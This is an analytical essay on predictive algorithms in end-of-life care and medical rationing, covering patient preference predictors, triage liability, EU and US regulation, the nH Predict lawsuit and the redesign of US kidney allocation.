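Hospitals have their own reasons to send dying patients elsewhere. In June 2023 NBC News reported claims that HCA Healthcare, one of the largest US hospital companies, pressed staff to steer families towards end-of-life care. NBC's sources included 27 doctors and six nurses, all current or former workers at 16 HCA hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Clinicians claim HCA hospitals push patients into end-of-life care to boost metrics*. Staff said that two hospitals used an algorithm called the "vulnerability index" to find the patients most likely to die soon, who then became candidates for palliative care. Since 2021, deaths in hospital had been one of ten quality measures that helped determine the incentive pay of HCA's top executives.

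On the same day, the trade union SEIU, which has a long history of disputes with HCA, published an analysis of claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Healthcare Dive (2023) reported that HCA's rate of transfers to hospice rose by more than half between 2017 and 2021, to nearly 40% above the national average. The share of transferred patients who died the same day rose from 7% to 18%. SEIU pointed out that HCA's mortality index leaves out deaths after discharge, so a transfer improves the score.

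HCA rejected these allegations. It said that its doctors decided patients' care using their independent judgment, that NBC had no tangible support for its claims, and that SEIU's report was propaganda. The report drew partly on a lawsuit by a former HCA surgery chief, who dropped it after the government declined to intervene. HCA also defended linking pay to mortality and length of stay, which are common measures of hospital quality. It did not comment to NBC on the algorithm.

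The transfer rates don't prove that HCA steered anyone, because a hospital that promptly offered hospice to everyone who wanted it would also have a high rate. The rise in same-day deaths is more worrying, because those patients had almost no time to benefit from hospice care. The problem may not be limited to HCA. NHPCO, the US hospice trade body, declined to comment on HCA in *Debunking Hospice Myths Propagated by Recent News Story*, but said it had raised concerns about hospitals pressing hospices to admit people in their last hours.

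No published evidence shows that the index changed any patient's care. To find out whether it did, investigators would need records showing who first suggested hospice, what the patient had already said, and whether similar patients went to hospice less often at HCA hospitals without the index. Regulators could remove the incentive to move dying patients by counting every death within 30 days of admission in the hospital's score, wherever the death happens.

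BJC shows that the same change can have several motives. Moore, speaking to organisations that try to limit the cost of care, noted that longer hospice stays substantially affect spending near the end of life. The patient may want the care that saves the hospital money, but only a record of the patient's wishes can show that.

### Predicting a choice the patient can't express

Some patients lose the ability to make decisions about their care before anyone has asked what they want. Most people leave no advance directive, and many directives don't address the dilemma that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* A relative or other surrogate then usually decides, and in many countries must follow a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual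 question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if they were able to, and the moral claim that acting on that decision is the right thing to do.

A model can address only the factual question. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor, which the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various imagined situations. Statisticians would fit a model to the answers. When a patient could no longer speak, staff would enter the same details about them and get the probability that a similar person would want the treatment.

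Such a model can never be more accurate than its inputs allow. If p is the share of people with the same recorded details who would accept the treatment, the best the model can do is predict the majority's choice, so:

Highest possible accuracy = average of the larger of p and 1 − p

Suppose half of patients belong to groups in which 80% would refuse a ventilator, and the other half to groups in which 60% would. Predicting refusal for everyone would be right 70% of the time. More survey data could not improve on that without new questions.

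*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training a large language model on the patient's own words, such as emails and social media posts. Staff would describe the medical situation to the model and ask what the patient would choose.

Two widows might be the same age, with the same education and church. One might have written to her sister that she would never want to live as their mother did after a stroke, while the other might have nursed a disabled husband for years and described those years as good. Rid and Wendler's model might give the same prediction for both women, but the personalised model could give different ones.

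*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* and other critiques question whether personalisation adds much. If the first widow's letter is that clear, her sister can show it to the doctor. If a patient never wrote about illness, the model has to infer a view on ventilators from posts about holidays and football, and may fall back on what people who write like that tend to want. The approach would help most when a patient left many scattered remarks that nobody has time to find. Software that found those remarks and showed them to the family might then be safer than software that answered for the patient.

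### How often relatives are right

Surrogates get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, according to a systematic review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues attribute these errors to stress, lack of time, misunderstanding and people's tendency to project their own views. The task is also painful. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that surrogates may feel solely responsible for a guess on which a loved one's life depends.

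By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. Relatives who are right two times in three do better than chance, but a more useful comparison is with always guessing the more common preference. If 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, answering "refuse" for everyone is right 70 times, slightly more often than the average relative. But it is wrong about all 30 patients who wanted the treatment, and some of them could die as a result. A relative who is right only 68 times might correctly identify 20 of those 30. Comparisons of models with relatives should therefore report mistaken refusals and mistaken acceptances separately, since a mistaken refusal may be impossible to undo.

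Rid and Wendler argued that their model would predict an average person's choice at least as accurately as surrogates do. That standard is modest if predicting the majority's choice for every patient can meet it. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) predicts that models built on an individual's own data will do much better, but this prediction does not come from a test.

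Recent research has not filled the gap. Nolan and colleagues explored whether language models could use a patient's values to advise surrogates, which is a different task from matching a choice the patient actually made. Survprompt predicts survival rather than patients' wishes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper favorable to such tools, says that research has yet to show whether AI predicts preferences better or worse than surrogates do.

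### The missing answer

Developers can train a model to predict death using recorded dates of death, but they seldom have a record of what an unconscious patient wanted, and each available substitute is flawed.

Hospital orders are the easiest data to collect. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study of seriously ill patients in which the orders in the medical record agreed with the patient's stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those orders would mostly learn what doctors wrote down, so it could predict future orders very well and still be a poor guide to what patients want.

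Orders not to attempt resuscitation also reflect patients' past experience of hospitals. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than White patients to have one, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model might therefore predict that a Black woman wants resuscitation because other Black patients wanted it out of fear of neglect, even though she might want it for a different reason or not want it at all.

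Surveys avoid the errors in hospital records, but respondents have to judge imagined situations. Many seriously ill people say that being incontinent or depending on a breathing tube would be as bad as death or worse. Some of them may later find life with a disability worth living, and others may find that they can't bear a treatment they had agreed to in theory.

Patients' wishes can also change after someone records them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways that were hard to predict. If every change reversed a yes-or-no choice, a model that predicted every recorded choice correctly would be right about only 70% of current choices. A model that was right about 80% of recorded choices would be right about 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62%, of current ones. Not every change is a full reversal,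 so the real loss of accuracy is probably smaller. Some of relatives' apparent errors in predicting patients' wishes may also come from patients changing their minds.

### Whether a prediction can respect a patient's autonomy

The main moral objection to Rid and Wendler's proposal is that a decision about someone's treatment should reflect that person's values, not correlations with age, race or income. Defenders can reply that relatives generalise too, as when a son assumes that no man of his father's generation would accept a carer. Even so, generalising about wishes is more troubling than generalising about survival, because patients can't choose how their disease progresses but are entitled to reject what people like them usually want.

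Personalisation answers part of this objection, because the prediction is based on what the patient wrote. It doesn't answer the complaint that even a correct prediction isn't a decision. Nobody would let software fill in someone's ballot, for example, even if it could predict their vote with 95% accuracy. The best reply is that an unconscious patient can't decide, so someone else must, and a relative's guess isn't the patient's decision either.

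The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told the journalist Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors can consult a prediction and give it some weight. This limit is sensible but may be hard to keep, because people tend to defer to software. If a model writes in a dying mother's style, her children might feel that they are hearing from her. The model could also give reasons that sound like hers but had no part in producing its answer. A plain probability, shown with the passages that support it, would be easier to question.

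Some people would rather have their husband or wife decide, even if a model would make fewer mistakes. Others wouldn't want anyone to search their emails. The only way to respect both wishes is to ask people in advance. But anyone who can answer questions about these preferences can also say something about treatment, so a health system should first help people record their treatment wishes while they can.

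### A study that could settle accuracy

The best test would use patients who can still state their wishes. Researchers would recruit people about to face a real decision, such as whether to accept a ventilator if their lung disease worsens or whether to start another round of chemotherapy. Before each patient chose, a relative, a doctor and both kinds of model would predict the choice without seeing one another's answers. The researchers would then check how often each prediction matched the patient's choice, and how often always predicting the most common choice would have been right. Since the patients would make their own decisions, a wrong prediction could not cause anyone's death.

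The study would need about 530 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy between relatives and a model. This assumes that relatives are right for 68% of patients and the model for 75%, and that exactly one of the two is right for a third of patients. Comparing mistaken refusals with mistaken acceptances, or one ethnic group with another, would take several times as many patients.

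Researchers could also show the model's prediction to a random half of the relatives before they answered. If those relatives answered more accurately than the others, and did not simply copy the model when it was wrong, that would support using the model as advice. Asking patients again some months later would show how quickly a prediction goes out of date.

People who can still make decisions may differ from those who can't. To check this, researchers could follow patients who lose that ability for a few days, through sedation or delirium, and ask them afterwards what they would have wanted. But only those who recovered could answer, and someone who is glad to be alive may find it hard to imagine having refused treatment.

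## Who is accountable and what the law requires

Suppose a flu epidemic has filled a hospital and one ventilator is left. Under the state's crisis plan, it goes to the patient with the lowest predicted risk of dying, and the hospital uses a company's software to make the predictions. The software gives Maria, who is 61 and has had kidney disease for years, a 70% risk of dying even on a ventilator. It gives a man of 58 a 60% risk. He gets the ventilator and lives, and she dies. A year later, researchers discover that the software counts long-standing kidney disease as new organ failure. Maria's risk was really 55%, so she should have come first.

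After a death like this, courts and regulators usually start by asking what duty each party had and whether it can show that it met that duty. This question is narrower than the one raised by critics of delegation, who worry that nobody is to blame.

### Four parties and their records

| Who might answer | What they would have to show | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It tested the software on people with kidney disease and warned hospitals of any errors it found | Test results for that group, the version in use, complaints from other hospitals |
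| Hospital | It checked the software on its own patients and acted on any warnings | Local test results, every candidate's data and score at the time, the number of free ventilators |
| Clinician | They entered the right data and used whatever discretion the plan allowed | Time-stamped entries, reasons for following or overriding the score |
| Public body | It had good grounds for the order of priority it chose, and reviewed them | The evidence it considered, minutes, public comments, review dates |

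Each of them can also say that someone else is responsible. The developer may have sold the software to warn of deterioration, not to ration ventilators. The hospital may have been unable to see how the model works. The doctor may not have been allowed to depart from the ranking, and the public body may have approved the plan without ever seeing the software. All of this could be true at once, so a contract or crisis plan should settle in advance who tests the software and for which patients.

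The ranking is the easiest record to lose, because blood results change within hours and developers update their software. Unless the hospital saved every candidate's data, nobody can work out later who would have come first under a corrected model.

Even with good records, a case may not reach trial. In April 2020 a New York law gave hospitals broad immunity for care affected by the pandemic, including decisions that resulted from shortages. The state repealed it a year later.

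### Proving that the score caused the death

Maria's family would have to prove that her score was wrong, that the right score would have given her the ventilator, and that the ventilator would have saved her. Researchers have established the first point, and a stored record of the ranking could establish the second. The third depends on what would have happened if she had received the ventilator, which nobody can observe.

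In England and much of the United States, a claimant must usually show that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm. Maria had a 45% chance of surviving on the ventilator, so her family could lose even if no one disputed the error. The House of Lords took this approach in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a doctor's delay had reduced a cancer patient's estimated chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. Some US states, however, award damages for the lost chance itself.

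The usual rule works badly for errors that affect many people. If the software wrongly denied ventilators to 100 patients like Maria, each with a 45% chance of surviving on one, about 45 of them would have lived without the error, but no family could prove that its relative was one of them. If each patient's chance had been 55%, all 100 families could win, although about 45 of the patients would have died even with a ventilator.

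Poor outcome data make the third point even harder. The 45% is an estimate from past patients, and a hospital that has long refused ventilators to people with kidney disease will have few survivors for the family to cite. A hospital also has trouble defending itself, because it can't show who would have died under another rule.

The error would also barely show in the hospital's total deaths. With the right scores, the ventilator would have gone to someone with a 45% chance of survival instead of a 40% chance. Each such mistake adds 0.05 deaths on average, even though Maria lost her whole chance.

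The EU is making some claims against developers easier. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume that point once the claimant has shown it is likely. National courts will have to decide whether a defect can be considered the likely cause of death when the patient would otherwise have had a 45% chance of survival.

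Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring things they can check without knowing what would have happened to the patient, such as whether the developer tested the software on people with kidney disease. Most of the rules that follow take this approach.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, lists uses of AI that count as high-risk. The list includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", as quoted in the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. Hospitals may use high-risk systems, but they and the developers must meet certain duties.

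Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

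It isn't yet clear which date applies to a given triage tool. The European Commission put its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* out for consultation until 23 July 2026. In the draft's examples, software that prioritises emergency patients is a listed use if it makes no clinical assessment. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that the draft also discusses triage systems that qualify as medical devices. Software that predicts critical illness from a patient's vital signs probably qualifies as a medical device.

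The difference matters to patients because two protections apply only to listed uses. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it, and public hospitals must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. A tool can apparently belong to both categories, since the omnibus provides that a system covered by both sets of rules goes through the medical-device assessment.

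Article 10 of the Act requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for bias and state what they assume the data measure. The maker of a cost-prediction tool would therefore have to defend using cost as a stand-in for illness. But even complete, error-free records would not show how patients would have fared under a different decision.

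Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A triage rule that no clinician may override would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. In emergency care, the Act therefore favours using models to advise clinicians rather than to make the decisions.

Old software may be exempt from these duties for years. A developer that put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties until it makes a significant change, although the original Act set a deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The exemption also gives developers a reason to delay improvements, including corrections for the kind of error that harmed Maria.

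The duty to report serious incidents starts on the same dates in 2027 and 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. An incident will be reported only if someone suspects that the AI contributed to the harm. When a patient with failing lungs dies without a ventilator, staff will probably attribute the death to the illness.

The Act doesn't mention organ allocation, but it lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. The Commission's examples include software that ranks people for limited hours of home care, and a model that ranks transplant candidates looks similar. But a short formula such as MELD may not count as AI, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

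### Decisions without a human

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions that national law authorises with safeguards. Organisations can use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest set out in law.

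A hospital can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone click "accept". In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. In organ allocation, a surgeon decides whether to accept a liver for the patient at the top of the list, but perhaps nobody considers the patient in fortieth place. For that patient, the ranking is close to a fully automated decision. A transplant service could still rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, but it would need safeguards.

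The same court held in another credit case, in February 2025, that a company must explain intelligibly how it used a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. By that standard, a hospital would have to tell Maria's family that her creatinine had lowered her priority, and roughly by how much.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules in 2025, but kept tighter limits for decisions that use health data. The European Commission proposed rewording the EU article in November 2025.

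### US rules on bias and software

A US regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The rule applies to paper flowcharts as well as software, so it covers a crisis plan based on SOFA. Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

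The duty to search for such tools has a gap, because a hospital that looked only for tools with race as an input would miss SOFA and the cost-prediction software. The general ban still applies to both. Patients can complain to the civil rights office of the US health department, which would then need outcome data for each group.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and some software counts as a device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises professionals is not a device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. The FDA's guidance, last revised in January 2026, treats urgent decisions differently because staff have no time for such a review. An emergency triage model could therefore need FDA clearance, while a tool that explains its advice on less urgent decisions might not. Hefter's claim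 in *Calculated Risks* (2021) that the FDA had no authority over any hospital allocation software is too broad today.

The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, so its clearance wouldn't settle whether a state should rank patients by survival. By contrast, the public can comment on the use of MELD, because federal rules require the transplant network to seek comment on its allocation policies.

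### Germany's two triage rulings

In December 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint from nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses. It held that parliament had breached the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people if intensive care ran short. The court accepted that doctors could consider a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. But professional guidelines also let them count frailty and other illnesses against a patient, and the court saw a risk that doctors would wrongly treat disability as a sign of a poor prognosis.

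Parliament responded in late 2022 with a law that allowed doctors to choose patients only by their current, short-term chance of survival. Two experienced specialists had to agree on each decision. The law also banned taking a ventilator from a patient who still needed it and giving it to someone else, so a hospital could not have used the New York guideline or the decision tree designed to replace it.

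Emergency and intensive-care doctors challenged the law, and the court declared the triage rules void in September 2025. It held that the rules restricted doctors' professional freedom and that the 16 states, not the federal parliament, had the power to make them. The court did not decide whether a state could ban the removal of ventilators.

The 2021 ruling on protecting disabled people still stands, but the federal law that implemented it is no longer in force, and states could adopt different rules. Doctors also have less legal certainty, since one who removes a ventilator that a patient still needs could face a homicide investigation, and a hospital's triage score would not protect that doctor, however accurate it was.

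### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known US lawsuit over a predictive model in healthcare concerns insurance coverage, not a shortage of beds or organs. UnitedHealth, the largest private insurer in Medicare, pays for some older patients to recover in nursing homes after leaving hospital. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need to stay. Patients and families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company relied on the tool instead of doctors when it cut off payment.

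Healthcare Dive reported that the complaint drew on an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that staff were under pressure to stop payment on the date the tool predicted. STAT also reported that managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

The complaint alleges that the tool has a 90% error rate, because reviewers reversed that share of appealed denials, and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to The Hospitalist. At those rates, if 100,000 people received denials, 200 would appeal and 180 would win. Those 200 cases are weak evidence about the other 99,800, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The figures are better evidence that most patients don't get an appeal than that 90% of all denials were wrong.

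UnitedHealth Group denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the tool as a guide to planning a patient's discharge. According to the company, care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, can approve coverage but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on the tool. But coordinators do use it to help decide when to review each patient, so even on the company's account, a prediction can influence when a patient's coverage comes into question.

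In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company assessed and paid the staff who made recommendations, and what its internal AI review board did (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company could withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, which the court did not consider relevant to a contract claim. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate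 for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That rise could have come from naviHealth's staff and policies as well as from the tool.

One of the plaintiffs' theories, set out in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the reviews they were promised. On that theory, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that another two weeks in a nursing home would have helped a particular patient. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue that the request came too late.

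No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). One plaintiff, William Hull, has died, and the plaintiffs have asked for the executors of his estate to take his place (*Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties*, 2026).

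A similar tool might face fewer duties in Europe. Under the Commission's draft examples, software that private health insurers use to handle claims is not high-risk, but software that helps a public authority decide on healthcare benefits is.

### Finding an error before a lawsuit does

Because courts are slow and proof is difficult, patients depend more on other checks. Several could have been in place before Maria's death, but not all of them would have found the error.

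If the developer had published its formula, outside researchers could have tested it on their own patients without asking permission, as anyone can with MELD. Publication helps less with a large neural network, and in either case someone needs the time and data to do the testing.

An appeal would probably have failed. Maria's blood results were correct and the software had processed them as designed, so a review limited to calculation errors would have found nothing wrong. She would have needed a reviewer who could consider whether the score suited someone with long-standing kidney disease and answer within the hour.

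Appeals can be fairly fast. Since 2011 a UK panel has considered patients who don't meet the usual criteria for the liver transplant list, and in the most urgent cases its members must reply within 12 hours. It approved 128 of the 149 appeals it received by the end of 2020. Of the 95 adults who then had a transplant, 90% were alive five years later, so applying the criteria strictly would have excluded people who did well. But hospitals, not patients, submit these appeals, and they probably put forward only strong cases. The panel also decides only who joins the list, not how patients are ranked by the liver score, so the UK review called for a separate appeals process.

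An audit is the most likely of these checks to have found the error. Suppose auditors examined 100 patients with stable kidney disease who received ventilators. If the software predicted 70 deaths and 55 occurred, the gap would be too large to put down to chance. Auditors can show that a score is wrong for a group even when no family could prove how it affected one patient. They need access to the saved scores and outcomes, and enough independence to publish an unwelcome result. But if hospitals had given ventilators to almost nobody with kidney disease, an audit would have had too few cases to reveal the error.

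Routine monitoring of total deaths would probably have missed the error. It is better suited to finding sudden changes, such as a faulty software update.

None of these checks can settle whether survival was the right basis for choosing between Maria and the man. To settle that, the public body would have had to consult people, including patients with kidney disease, before adopting the plan.

### Ten years to redesign the kidney queue

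The redesign of US kidney allocation used all of these checks except individual appeals. David Robinson tells its history in *Voices in the Code* (2022) and groups the methods under participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing.

Under the old rules, a candidate's priority depended largely on waiting time. A kidney that could have lasted decades might go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient might receive one that soon failed. The transplant network's kidney committee began work on new rules in about 2004.

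In 2007 the committee presented LYFT, a score based on years of life gained, at a public meeting in Dallas. LYFT would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. Patients and doctors objected to that shift and to a calculation that few of them could follow or trust. Simulations had shown who would gain and lose, so people could argue about the effects without understanding the statistics. The committee eventually dropped the score.

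Its next plan, in 2011, reserved the best 20% of kidneys for the 20% of candidates likely to live longest with one. The rest would have gone first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that matching by age could break the law against age discrimination, so the committee dropped that part as well. The network's board approved the final version in June 2013, and it took effect in December 2014.

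The final rules still matched the best 20% of kidneys with the 20% of candidates who had the longest expected survival. The survival score uses only age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any previous transplant, so patients can check theirs with an online calculator. For most other kidneys, waiting time still matters most, but it now counts from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. That change helped patients referred late, many of them Black. The rules also gave much higher priority to patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys.

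The consultation therefore led to rules that statisticians alone might not have chosen. They were expected to add fewer years of life than LYFT, but they protected older patients and were easier to understand. Since then, the network and its research registry have regularly published figures on who receives kidneys and how long they survive, so outsiders can compare the results with the forecasts.

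But the participants were not representative of patients. Transplant professionals had the time and knowledge to follow a technical debate for ten years, while people on dialysis often spend three days a week in treatment. Someone whose doctor had never mentioned a transplant was unlikely to attend. The process also left in place the race-adjusted estimate of kidney function, which the network did not ban until 2022.

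The delay also did harm. Officials forecast that the new rules would add about 8,380 years of life for each year's recipients. By that estimate, patients lost more than 12,000 years of life in the 18 months between approval and launch alone. The same figure can't be applied to the whole decade, because the final rules did not exist in 2004 and the debate helped to produce them. But the network could have introduced some changes separately, such as counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, which required no survival score.

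A court case can force a much faster change. In November 2017, a 21-year-old woman in New York who needed new lungs challenged a rule that offered donor lungs first to patients in the donor's local area, even if someone sicker was waiting just outside it. Within a week, the network replaced the local areas with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital. Patients elsewhere, some of whom lost priority, had no chance to comment before the change.

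A transplant service could avoid both extremes by immediately correcting a proven error for a fixed period, then consulting the public before making the correction permanent. A change in whose life takes priority should wait for the consultation, but the consultation should have a published deadline so that people who benefit from the old rule can't keep it by prolonging the debate.
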